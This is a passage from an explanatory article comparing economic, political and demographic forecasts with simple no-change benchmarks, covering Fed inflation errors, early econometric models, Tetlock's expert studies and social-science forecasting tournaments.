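| Year | Foreseeable pressure | Unemployment gap the bank sets | Surprise | Inflation | Inflation with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +2 | +0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −2 | +0.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

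The correlation between the unemployment gap and inflation is exactly zero, so an economist who fitted a Phillips curve to these data would estimate β as 0, when the true value is 0.5. If the bank offset only 80 per cent of the pressure, the fitted relation would have the wrong sign, with high unemployment followed by slightly higher inflation.

The argument explains why unemployment is a poor predictor of inflation, but not why last year's inflation is a good one. In the example, the best forecast is 2 per cent every year, and repeating last year's figure gives an RMSE about 41 per cent larger. The no-change forecast does well only if the level of inflation that the bank aims for or tolerates drifts, as Stock and Watson's trend does. Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon, whom Stock and Watson cite, found that a constant forecast of 2 per cent beat the past-year average two years ahead in 1995–2007,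 though not one year ahead. They chose the 2 per cent after seeing the data.

It is also uncertain whether better policy weakened the relation between unemployment and inflation. An economic letter from the San Francisco Fed (2002) lists changes in monetary policy, the age structure of the workforce and productivity as possible causes. Stock and Watson call monetary policy the obvious explanation, but warn that obvious explanations are not always right. They also point out that the economy became steadier after 1984, and when unemployment varies less, it can explain less of the change in inflation.

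In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson ask whether forecasters should change their inflation forecast if they learn that unemployment will jump by two percentage points next quarter. Most statistical studies imply that they should ignore the news, but Stock and Watson suspect that a working forecaster would lower the forecast. By the thermostat argument, the answer depends on why unemployment rises. The forecast should stay the same if the central bank is raising unemployment to offset upward pressure on prices, but it should fall if a recession has caught the bank unprepared.

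### The surge of 2021–2024

A central bank can offset only the inflationary pressure it foresees, and in 2021 the Fed foresaw very little. In *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025) describe what they and their colleagues on the Fed staff expected at each stage. Before the pandemic, the staff used a Phillips curve in which inflation had a stable long-run trend, responded weakly to unemployment and was little affected by supply shocks. This model had described inflation well since the mid-1990s, although the staff did not fully understand why the response to unemployment had become so weak.

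In March 2021 the staff expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to rise from 1.4 per cent in 2020 to 2.2 per cent in 2021. They raised the forecast to 3.1 per cent in July and 4.0 per cent in October. By January 2022 the figure for 2021 was 4.6 per cent. A shortage of computer chips had pushed up car prices, and travel prices had rebounded. The staff thought both increases were temporary, and they kept underestimating inflation until late 2022.

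The staff then began using new kinds of data to judge where demand exceeded supply in the markets for goods and labour, adjusted their inflation models and built additional ones. They kept the assumption that long-run expectations would stay near the Fed's 2 per cent target, and this seems to have worked well. Peneva and colleagues report that the changes improved the forecasts over time, but they are unsure how far the lessons will apply to other episodes.

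Other forecasters made the same mistake. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares forecasts by households and private economists with those by members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points for forecasts about a year ahead.

| Forecaster | Inflation measure | Before the pandemic | Forecasts from 2020–23 |
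|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC | Core consumer spending prices | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Core consumer spending prices | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Blue Chip economists | Consumer price index | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, Michigan survey | Consumer price index | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households, New York Fed survey | Consumer price index | 1.83 | 2.55 |

Households had been much less accurate than economists, but in these years the households in the Michigan survey did better. They had always expected more inflation than economists did, which helped them once it arrived. Even after the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's average earlier error, the households' error was 2.48 points, compared with 3.01 for the economists.

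Some households may have been making something like a no-change forecast. In the New York Fed survey, expectations lagged actual inflation by exactly one year. That cannot be the whole explanation, because households raised their forecasts in early 2020, before inflation rose. Age also mattered. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) found that in February 2021 the median respondent over 60, old enough to remember the 1970s, expected 4 per cent inflation, while the median respondent under 40 expected 3 per cent.

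The same paper shows that drawing on the 1970s could also have helped a model. A small statistical model fitted to the full history predicted about 3.5 per cent inflation for 2021, but monthly inflation that year averaged an annual rate of 6.9 per cent. The same model fitted only to 1973–80 came much closer. Stevanović argues that in December 2020 rising commodity prices and strained supply chains already suggested using the 1970s, though the right decade is much easier to choose in hindsight.

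The FOMC's December projections can be compared directly with a no-change forecast. In the table, the no-change forecast repeats core inflation for the year just ending. This gives it a slight advantage, because the FOMC did not yet have that year's final figure.

| Made in | For | FOMC | No change | Outcome | FOMC's miss | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2021 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
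| December 2020 | 2022 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| December 2021 | 2022 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| December 2021 | 2023 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The FOMC's forecasts missed by an average of 2.1 percentage points and the no-change forecasts by 2.0, which is effectively a tie with only four overlapping forecasts. Neither predicted the surge. The no-change forecast was far more accurate than the FOMC's once inflation was high and stayed high, but less accurate when inflation fell.

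*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) also finds that the no-change forecast did well near the top of the surge. Inflation peaked at 8.98 per cent in the paper's test period, and the no-change forecast made three months earlier was 0.42 percentage points too low, compared with 0.73 for an AR(1) and 2.53 for the worst model. This is only one month, and it favours the no-change forecast because models that predict a return to normal inflation will be too low at a peak.

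When inflation fell, the FOMC's projections became more accurate than the no-change forecast. From December 2022 they were again close to actual inflation, while repeating the 4.7 per cent of 2022 would have overstated inflation in 2023 by 1.6 points. The FOMC had some control over that outcome, since it sets interest rates and its members base their projections on the rates they think appropriate.

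## Do models of the whole economy and professional forecasters beat it?

Economists first used no-change forecasts to test models of a whole national economy. These models have an equation for each major quantity, such as consumption, investment and wages. The equations have to be solved together because the quantities affect one another. For example, higher investment raises incomes, which raises consumption.

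### The test of 1948

In the 1940s Lawrence Klein, who later won a Nobel prize for this kind of work, built a sixteen-equation model of the American economy from interwar data. Andrew Marshall tested it against data for 1946 and 1947, and several equations failed badly. He also compared the model's errors with those of two "naive models", the no-change forecast and a forecast that repeated the latest change, like the momentum rule for unemployment.

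*A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ 1951) replaced or dropped the failed equations, added the two post-war years to the data and forecast 1948. Christ gave the model the true 1948 values of the variables it took as given, as Meese and Rogoff later did with exchange-rate models. The table compares some of the model's forecasts with no-change forecasts. Output, income, consumption and investment are in billions of 1934 dollars, the wage bill is in billions of current dollars, and employment is in millions.

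| Variable | 1947 (the no-change forecast) | Model's forecast | Actual 1948 | Model's miss | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output | 87.3 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| Disposable income | 78.2 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Consumption | 81.7 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Investment | 2.27 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Private employment | 51.0 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Private wage bill | 104.7 | 107.6 | 114.7 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
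| Price level (1934 = 1) | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The no-change forecast was closer than the model's for 7 of the 13 variables, and so was the rule that repeats the latest change. The model got the direction of change wrong for six variables. It forecast a 17 per cent fall in private output, but output rose by 3 per cent.

Yet nine of the ten estimated equations fitted 1948 about as well as they had fitted earlier years. Christ pointed out that an equation can pass this test by having been inaccurate all along. He also noticed that the variables the no-change forecast predicted better than the model were mostly those that had moved less than usual, while the model did better mostly on those that had moved more.

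### Friedman's objection and Klein's reply

Milton Friedman, who commented on the paper, saw the no-change forecast as a baseline for judging other forecasts, not as a serious way to predict the economy. An economic model contains a theory of why things change. Friedman argued that if it does no better than a forecast that assumes nothing is causing change, it has captured none of the important causes.

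Christ had suggested that a model might still be useful for predicting the effects of a new policy, which a naive forecast can't do. Friedman replied that the naive forecast does predict those effects, because it predicts that there will be none. He considered it an act of faith to trust the model's estimates of policy effects, since they came from the same year-to-year changes that the model had just failed to predict. He admitted that one year proved little, but he expected similar models to fail too and thought economists should first study parts of the economy separately.

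Klein blamed Christ's data and methods. Christ's figures showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent from 1946 to 1947, even though employment rose by 2.5 million and the index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein also thought no competent forecaster would use a model so mechanically. Consumers had been spending more than the equations predicted, and a forecaster would have allowed for that.

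Klein solved a smaller system of six equations for 1948 and beat each naive model on four of the six variables. But it lost to no change on the two largest, missing disposable income by about 12 billion dollars and consumption by about 10 billion, against 1.7 and 1.1 billion for no change. Klein offered the exercise only as a challenge to Christ's results and agreed that a single year could not settle the matter.

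Christ accepted many of the criticisms of the data and said the paper's value lay in its methods. He also explained why counting successes is a poor way to score a model. Anyone can define new variables by adding and subtracting the old ones, and a suitable choice could turn 6 successes out of 13 into 93 out of 100 without changing the model.

Friedman returned to the subject in 1957 with Gary Becker, in a dispute described in *Friedman, Becker, and Klein on statistical illusions*. Model builders often judged their work by how well it predicted consumption when income was known. Suppose that

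C = a + b × Y + u

Y = C + I

where C is consumption, Y is income, I is investment and u is the error in the consumption equation. Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (a + I + u) / (1 − b)

If b = 0.8, an error of 1 billion dollars in the consumption equation becomes an error of 5 billion in income. With income at 100 billion and consumption at 80 billion, a 1.25 per cent error in consumption becomes a 5 per cent error in income. An equation can therefore look accurate on its own and still give poor forecasts as part of a model.

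### From one model to seven

Koopmans (1956), in *The Klein-Goldberger Forecasts for 1951, 1952 and 1954, Compared with Naive-Model Forecasts*, applied the same kind of test to a newer model by Klein and Arthur Goldberger. Economists kept testing successive versions for years, and Cooper (1972) summarises the results in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*. Christ found that naive forecasts did better than the first two versions. Daniel Suits found that a later version beat the same naive forecasts, but Jon Cunnyngham found that autoregressions did better than the model.

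By then several groups had built larger models with quarterly data. Their published forecasts were hard to compare because they covered different periods and the models took different things as given. A model that takes exports as known, for instance, has an unfair advantage in predicting GNP over one that must forecast them. Cooper therefore estimated seven models on the same data by equivalent methods, and compared their forecasts for later quarters with those of a mechanical scheme that contained no economics. None was clearly the best, and in general they were no more accurate than the mechanical scheme.

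The model builders' main defence was again that nobody used the models this way. Forecasters routinely adjusted the equations by hand, and Michael Evans and Gerard Adams, who worked on one of the seven models, argued that good forecasting could not be mechanical. Cooper agreed that real forecasts need judgement, but wanted to measure what the equations contributed on their own.

The adjustment brings a model closer to a no-change forecast. Christ's consumption equation, even with the true income for 1948, predicted 76.0 billion dollars, 6.9 billion less than people spent. A forecaster who expects the shortfall to last will add 6.9 billion to the equation's figure for 1949. The forecast then starts from actual 1948 consumption, and the equation supplies only the expected change. Fildes and Stekler (1999) reviewed American and British forecasts in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting* and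 concluded that the evidence clearly favours such use of judgement.

### Models with forward-looking households and firms

Many central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb their plans. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a well-known DSGE model on real-time American data. Its forecasts of growth and inflation were about as good as those of Federal Reserve staff and statistical models, but all of these forecasts explained very little of what happened.

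Edge and Gürkaynak's data came from the calm decades before 2008, when there was less movement to predict, and the thermostat argument follows from the model itself. For both reasons, they did not conclude that the model was wrong. But a wrong model could have the same implication, so they concluded that forecasting accuracy in those years was a poor way to judge any model.

In later comparisons, simple autoregressions typically forecast growth more accurately than the DSGE model at short horizons and less accurately at long ones. The reverse was true for inflation, and the rankings also changed over time.

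Models that draw on a hundred or more economic indicators have a better record on monthly activity. *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017) compared five classes of model. Models with many indicators and averages of several models' forecasts were best at predicting growth in industrial production and employment, and random walks with and without drift were worst. Since a random walk with drift predicts average growth, this is evidence that activity is partly predictable. But the best form of the equations kept changing, which makes it harder to choose a model in advance.

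### What professional forecasters know, and when

Professional forecasters usually beat naive benchmarks. *Has Macro Forecasting Failed*, a Cato Institute article, compares forecasters' errors with those from repeating the last level, repeating the last change, predicting the historical average and fitting an autoregression. The forecasters did better in every case listed, though they were only slightly better than vector autoregressions.

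Some of this success comes from knowing more about the present. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters answer the first-quarter questionnaire by about mid-February, when they already have the first estimate of the previous quarter's growth and January's unemployment and interest rates. Estimating the current quarter from such partial data is called nowcasting. The simple no-change forecast repeats the previous quarter's average and doesn't use January's data.

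*Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) compared the survey's forecasts with no-change forecasts made from the data available at the time. The table shows relative RMSEs for growth and unemployment in 1985–2007 and for the ten-year government bond rate in 1993–2007. The columns marked "calculated" show what two simple rules would achieve in theory.

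| Quarter forecast | Growth: survey | Growth: always predict the mean (calculated) | Unemployment: survey | Bond rate: survey | Bond rate: repeat the rate at the end of month one (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 ahead | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 2 ahead | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 ahead | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
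| 4 ahead | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The survey beat the no-change forecast of growth by 22 to 32 per cent, but growth is not persistent, so the historical mean is the harder benchmark. The calculated column uses Lunsford and West's correlation of 0.39 and the formula for a first-order autoregression. It suggests the professionals forecast much better than the mean for the current quarter, equally well for the next, and slightly worse after that. The correlation comes from a different sample and the calculation assumes the mean is known, so small differences in that column mean little. But Stark's own comparison with an autoregression shows the same pattern. The survey's error was 19 per cent smaller for the current quarter, while the difference was at most 2 per cent for two or more quarters ahead.

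Even the survey's current-quarter advantage depends partly on which estimate of growth is used to score it. Stark compared the forecasts with the government's initial estimate and then with later revisions. The survey's RMSE for the current quarter was 1.40 percentage points against the initial estimate and 1.92 against the figures published by 2010, and its lead over the autoregression shrank from 19 to 9 per cent.

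For the bond rate, knowing the first month of the quarter can explain the whole advantage. Suppose that daily rates follow a random walk, and measure time in quarters so that the steps in one quarter have a total variance of 1. Repeating the last quarter's average as a forecast for k quarters ahead then has an error variance of k + 2/3. Repeating the rate at the end of the current quarter's first month has an error variance of k, so its relative RMSE is

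√(k / (k + 2/3))

for k of 1 or more. For the current quarter, the forecaster averages the month already known with the latest rate for the other two months, which gives 0.38.

The professionals did worse than these theoretical figures at every horizon, even though they had about two more weeks of data. Their errors one to four quarters ahead were 10 to 13 per cent larger. Stark similarly found that the survey's error for the next quarter was 12 per cent smaller than that of the no-change forecast, but no smaller than that of an autoregression that included the latest monthly rates. Autoregressions without monthly data had an error four quarters ahead about 23 per cent larger than that of the no-change forecast.

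Professional forecasters have a clearer advantage in predicting unemployment. Part of the survey's lead again came from the first month's figure, but the professionals' error was still 15 to 21 per cent smaller at every horizon than that of an autoregression that included this figure. Unemployment tends to fall slowly for years and then rise for several quarters in a row, so recent changes help to predict later ones. Economists can also see signs of weakness, such as falling orders, before firms cut jobs.

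### Central banks

Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), has published an assessment of its own forecasts. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (Tulip and Wallace 2012) compares them with a simple benchmark for each variable. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points for forecasts three and seven quarters ahead.

| Variable and benchmark | Quarters ahead | RBA | Benchmark | Ratio |
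|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, no change | 3 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment, no change | 7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| GDP growth over four quarters, historical mean | 3 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| GDP growth over four quarters, historical mean | 7 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The Reserve Bank of Australia's (RBA's) unemployment forecasts were slightly better than no change in the first year and slightly worse in the second. Its growth forecasts were no better than assuming average growth since 1959. Private forecasters' average prediction of growth had a root mean squared error only about 10 per cent smaller than the RBA's at most horizons. None of these differences is statistically significant. Only 22 per cent of the RBA's forecasts of growth over the next four quarters came within half a percentage point of the outcome.

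The bank did better on inflation. For underlying inflation, which leaves out volatile price changes, its error three quarters ahead was 26 per cent smaller than that of the no-change forecast. For headline consumer prices it was 53 per cent smaller, but Tulip and Wallace attribute much of that to a new sales tax in 2000. The government had announced the tax in advance, so the RBA could include the price jump in its forecasts from early 1999. A no-change forecast missed the jump and then wrongly predicted that inflation would stay high.

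Other forecasters have had similar results to the RBA's. Tulip and Wallace list studies in which growth forecasts by the Federal Reserve, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and private economists explained little or none of the variation in outcomes. They also quote Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, who found that the bank's forecasts were no guide to how output growth or inflation would differ from trend more than a year ahead.

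### Recessions

Growth forecasts matter most before a recession, but forecasters rarely predict recessions. In *How accurate are private sector forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined forecasts for dozens of countries in the 1990s. Private economists predicted only two of about sixty recessions a year ahead, and the IMF's forecasts had a similar record.

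Professional forecasts may add little when a recession is about to begin. In October 2007, two months before the American recession began, unemployment was 4.7 per cent, and most members of the FOMC projected a rate of 4.8 or 4.9 per cent for the last quarter of 2008. The actual rate was 6.9 per cent, so the committee missed by about 2 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 2.2. Stark's sample stops at the end of 2007, so the survey's good record on unemployment does not include this episode.

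The way forecasters report their views is partly responsible. Suppose that there is a 15 per cent chance of a recession next year, with growth of −2 per cent, and an 85 per cent chance of growth of 3 per cent. The single number that minimises the expected squared error is

0.15 × (−2) + 0.85 × 3 = 2.25 per cent

A forecaster with the right probabilities will therefore publish 2.25 per cent and miss by 4.25 points if the recession comes. The forecaster would publish a negative figure only if they thought a recession was more than 60 per cent likely, and the evidence a year ahead is seldom that strong. A published probability of recession would show whether the forecaster had seen the risk rising.

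## Do experts beat it on social and political trends?

Many political questions, such as whether a government will fall or a country will split, have no data series to extrapolate. For these questions, the no-change forecast is that the current situation will last. To compare experts with this forecast, researchers ask them how probable each outcome is and score their answers once the outcome is known.

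### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known test of this kind during the Cold War, after hearing eminent experts confidently contradict one another about the Soviet Union. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) recounts that over 20 years he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

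The estimates cover about 28,000 predictions, with roughly three estimates for each, because most questions offered three possible futures. Keenan (2006), in *Experts make bad predictions*, quotes a review that lists them: the status quo continues, there is more of something, or there is less of it. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives an example in which experts divided ten points among three ranges of GDP growth: below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, and above 3.25 per cent.

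Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 20 per cent of the outcomes rated at 20 per cent happen. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to outcomes that happen and low ones to outcomes that do not. Someone who always states the average frequency of an outcome is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

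The average expert was only slightly more accurate than someone who gives all three outcomes the same probability, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). For GDP growth, such a rule is a no-change forecast of the growth rate. Statistical models that used past values of several variables were the most accurate.

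Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and they were overconfident. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15 per cent of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27 per cent of their "sure things" did not.

Expertise still helped, since the experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only a few sensible answers, which favored random guessing. Collins accepts this but thinks the simple extrapolation rules are the proper benchmark, and the experts lost to those too. The experts were also answering a survey and probably didn't build a model for each question. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability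 Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They still report that experts had trouble beating base rates, the past frequencies of each outcome, for changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for the two extremes. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and often call outcomes certain or impossible, while foxes draw on many sources, weigh conflicting considerations and doubt their own conclusions. Hedgehogs did worse than the chimpanzee's random guesses, but foxes did better and sometimes also beat the extrapolation rules by a small margin. Experts with the highest media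 profiles tended to do worse than less famous colleagues, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

One reason for the gap is that foxes learned more from their mistakes. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount required by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 19 per cent of that amount.

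Averaging forecasts within each group improved accuracy, because individual errors partly cancel. The foxes' averaged forecast beat about 70 per cent of individual foxes, and the hedgehogs' beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. The two averaged forecasts were about equally accurate.

Open-mindedness also had a drawback. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, he had some of them divide the question into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the foxes' added up to 2.09. After the foxes scaled them back to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

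Tetlock's team later entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the team's success to finding talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts. The best of these forecasters, known as superforecasters, have since become a benchmark for AI systems.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions looked no more than five years ahead, but a few covered 10 and 25 years, and Tetlock and colleagues could not finish scoring these until 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. Thirty-four forecasters answered similar questions in 1997 and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

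The paper uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose that a share p of the events happen. A no-change forecast gives every event a probability of 0, so it scores 1 whenever an event happens and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. Always stating the base rate p gives

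p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

which is only slightly lower when events are rare.

| Question | Years ahead | No change (equals the share that changed) | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
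| Borders and secessions | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secessions | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secessions | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat the no-change forecast at 10 and 25 years, even though the base rates in the table come from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. The forecasters mostly agreed with the no-change forecast, giving a probability of zero in 65 per cent of their answers. They beat it by identifying the few places where change was likely. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 per cent to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 per cent. Border specialists had no such advantage over other forecasters.

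The evidence is thin. All the nuclear successes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and India had already exploded a device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they say their samples are too small for sweeping conclusions. The study does suggest that experts can beat a no-change forecast of rare events when the causes build up slowly and visibly, as they do in a weapons programme.

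### The Forecasting Collaborative

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of scientists to forecast twelve monthly measures of social and political trends in the United States. Three measured positive emotion, negative emotion and life satisfaction from the language of Twitter posts. Polls measured support for each main party and political polarisation, which is the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. The other six came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias against African Americans and Asian Americans and of the association of men with careers and women with family. Each bias has an explicit measure, based on what people say, and an implicit one, based on how fast they pair words or pictures.

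In the first tournament, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and submitted 359 sets of monthly forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams used data up to September 2020 to submit 546 sets for the last six of those months. The teams could use any method. Using the same data as the first tournament's teams, 802 members of the public also made the first tournament's forecasts.

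The Collaborative also simulated three statistical benchmarks 10,000 times each:

- The historical mean draws values at random from the past data.
- The random walk draws past monthly changes at random, with an allowance for the link between neighbouring months.
- The linear regression extends a straight line fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of the past.

The paper scores forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average error divided by the average size of the monthly change in the earlier data. A MASE of 1 is hard to achieve here because the forecasts ran from 2 to 13 months past the last data point in the first tournament and from 2 to 7 months in the second. If the series were random walks, a no-change forecast would have a MASE of about 2.7 in the first tournament and 2.1 in the second. The table shows the teams' average MASE.

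| Series | First tournament | Second tournament | Teams significantly beat all three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender–career bias, explicit | 1.04 | 1.23 | first |
| Positive emotion | 1.22 | 0.83 | neither |
| Gender–career bias, implicit | 1.37 | 0.95 | second |
| Political polarisation | 1.92 | 2.31 | neither |
| Bias against Asian Americans, implicit | 2.19 | 1.07 | second |
| Support for Democrats | 3.05 | 2.61 | neither |
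| Bias against Asian Americans, explicit | 3.41 | 1.59 | second |
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | 2.20 | neither |
| Negative emotion | 3.75 | 2.72 | neither |
| Bias against African Americans, explicit | 4.68 | 1.79 | second |
| Support for Republicans | 5.30 | 4.19 | neither |
| Bias against African Americans, implicit | 5.92 | 2.34 | second |

The teams of scientists beat all three benchmarks on one of twelve series in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the second tournament, their errors on polarisation were about twice those of the straight-line forecast. The average error of the three benchmarks was 1.43 times the teams', however, so the teams did have some advantage by then.

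The random draws may have made the benchmarks too easy to beat. A plain no-change forecast repeats the latest value, but a simulated random walk adds random steps to it. If the Collaborative scored each simulated path separately, those steps would double the error variance and make the typical error about 41 per cent larger. In three of the teams' five wins in the second tournament, the closest benchmark's error was only 35 to 39 per cent larger than theirs, so the random steps could explain the gap.

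Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They were significantly more accurate on life satisfaction, polarisation and both measures of gender bias, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. For the other eight series, the evidence favoured no difference between the two groups.

### Which teams did better

Teams that used past data were more accurate than the teams that relied on theory or intuition, who made about 40 per cent of the forecasts. Theory and intuition did not produce the more accurate forecasts in any series, and in the first tournament they did no better than the public. Simple statistical methods were more accurate than complicated ones, and adding variables, such as the expected course of the pandemic, did not improve accuracy.

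Teams also did better if a member had published on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. All these differences were small, and together the teams' methods and characteristics explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy. Only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was among the winners of the second.

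### Pandemic, noise and volunteers

The forecasts covered the first year of Covid-19, so the result may not apply to ordinary times. The pandemic caused part of the error. Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, but in the first tournament the average MASE fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six, because many series jumped and then moved back towards normal. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from the pandemic's first months.

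But the same shock affected the statistical benchmarks, and the scientists knew in May 2020 that a pandemic was under way. The Collaborative had chosen these subjects partly because existing theories linked them to disease or isolation. Yet many forecasts began near the last few data points and predicted too little change, much as a no-change forecast would. The Collaborative acknowledges that social scientists might do better in calmer times, but its data are not enough to tell whether they would.

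The series were also short. With 39 observations, the approximate break-even formula for a first-order autoregression implies that estimating even the correct model beats a no-change forecast only if φ is below about 0.90. This may help explain why simple methods did well. Teams could use other data, but the study did not test whether a longer history would have helped.

Monthly noise is a less convincing explanation. If a series is pure noise around a fixed mean, repeating the last value gives a MASE of about 1, and forecasting the mean gives about 0.7. An error of four or five times the usual monthly change means that the series moved to a new level. Poor measurement does not explain the pattern either. Party support was among the hardest series to forecast even though its polls were among the most reliable sources, while gender bias scores from self-selected volunteers were among the easiest.

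The forecasters were volunteers too, and the Collaborative offered them publicity and co-authorship but did not pay them for accuracy. The Collaborative replies that many were established scholars, and scientists with doctorates made 73 per cent of the first tournament's forecasts. Only a random sample of social scientists could rule out self-selection. Still, even the five best forecasts for each series, chosen once the results were known, had larger errors than a simple linear regression about half the time.

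*Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a parallel project that asked psychologists for quicker judgements. In April 2020, 401 scientists from 39 countries predicted how American society would change over six months, one year and two years. A second group of 316 scientists did the same after the first peak of the pandemic, alongside 394 members of the public. The researchers could check the first group's predictions on seven subjects, including trust and depression, and the second group's on ten. The psychologists were no more accurate than the public, though they were less sure of their predictions, and neither specific expertise nor experience helped much. The article reports a comparison with lay people, not with a no-change forecast, so the result tests the value of expertise more than how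 hard a no-change forecast is to beat.

### Birth rates

Demographers have far longer records and more specialised models, and a test of their methods avoids most of these objections. *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* (Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä, 2018) compares 20 methods, with 162 variants, for predicting how many children the women born in a given year (a birth cohort) will have had by age 40. The main data cover 1,096 cohorts from 29 countries between 1891 and 2013.

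The no-change method in this field is to freeze birth rates at their latest level for each age:

completed fertility = children born so far + sum of the latest birth rates at the ages still to come

Suppose women now turning 30 have had 1.10 children on average, and this year's birth rates at later ages add up to 0.70. The no-change forecast is then 1.80 children per woman. If these women are postponing births and go on to have 0.80 more, the true figure will be 1.90, and the forecast will be about 5 per cent too low.

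Only four of the 19 other methods consistently beat frozen rates. Two, by Myrskylä and colleagues and by de Beer, are simple extrapolations. The other two, by Schmertmann and colleagues and by Ševčíková and colleagues, are Bayesian methods that start from patterns in many countries and revise them using each country's own data. The table shows percentage errors, with relative RMSEs calculated from the published figures.

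| Method | Half of errors below | Average error | Relative RMSE |
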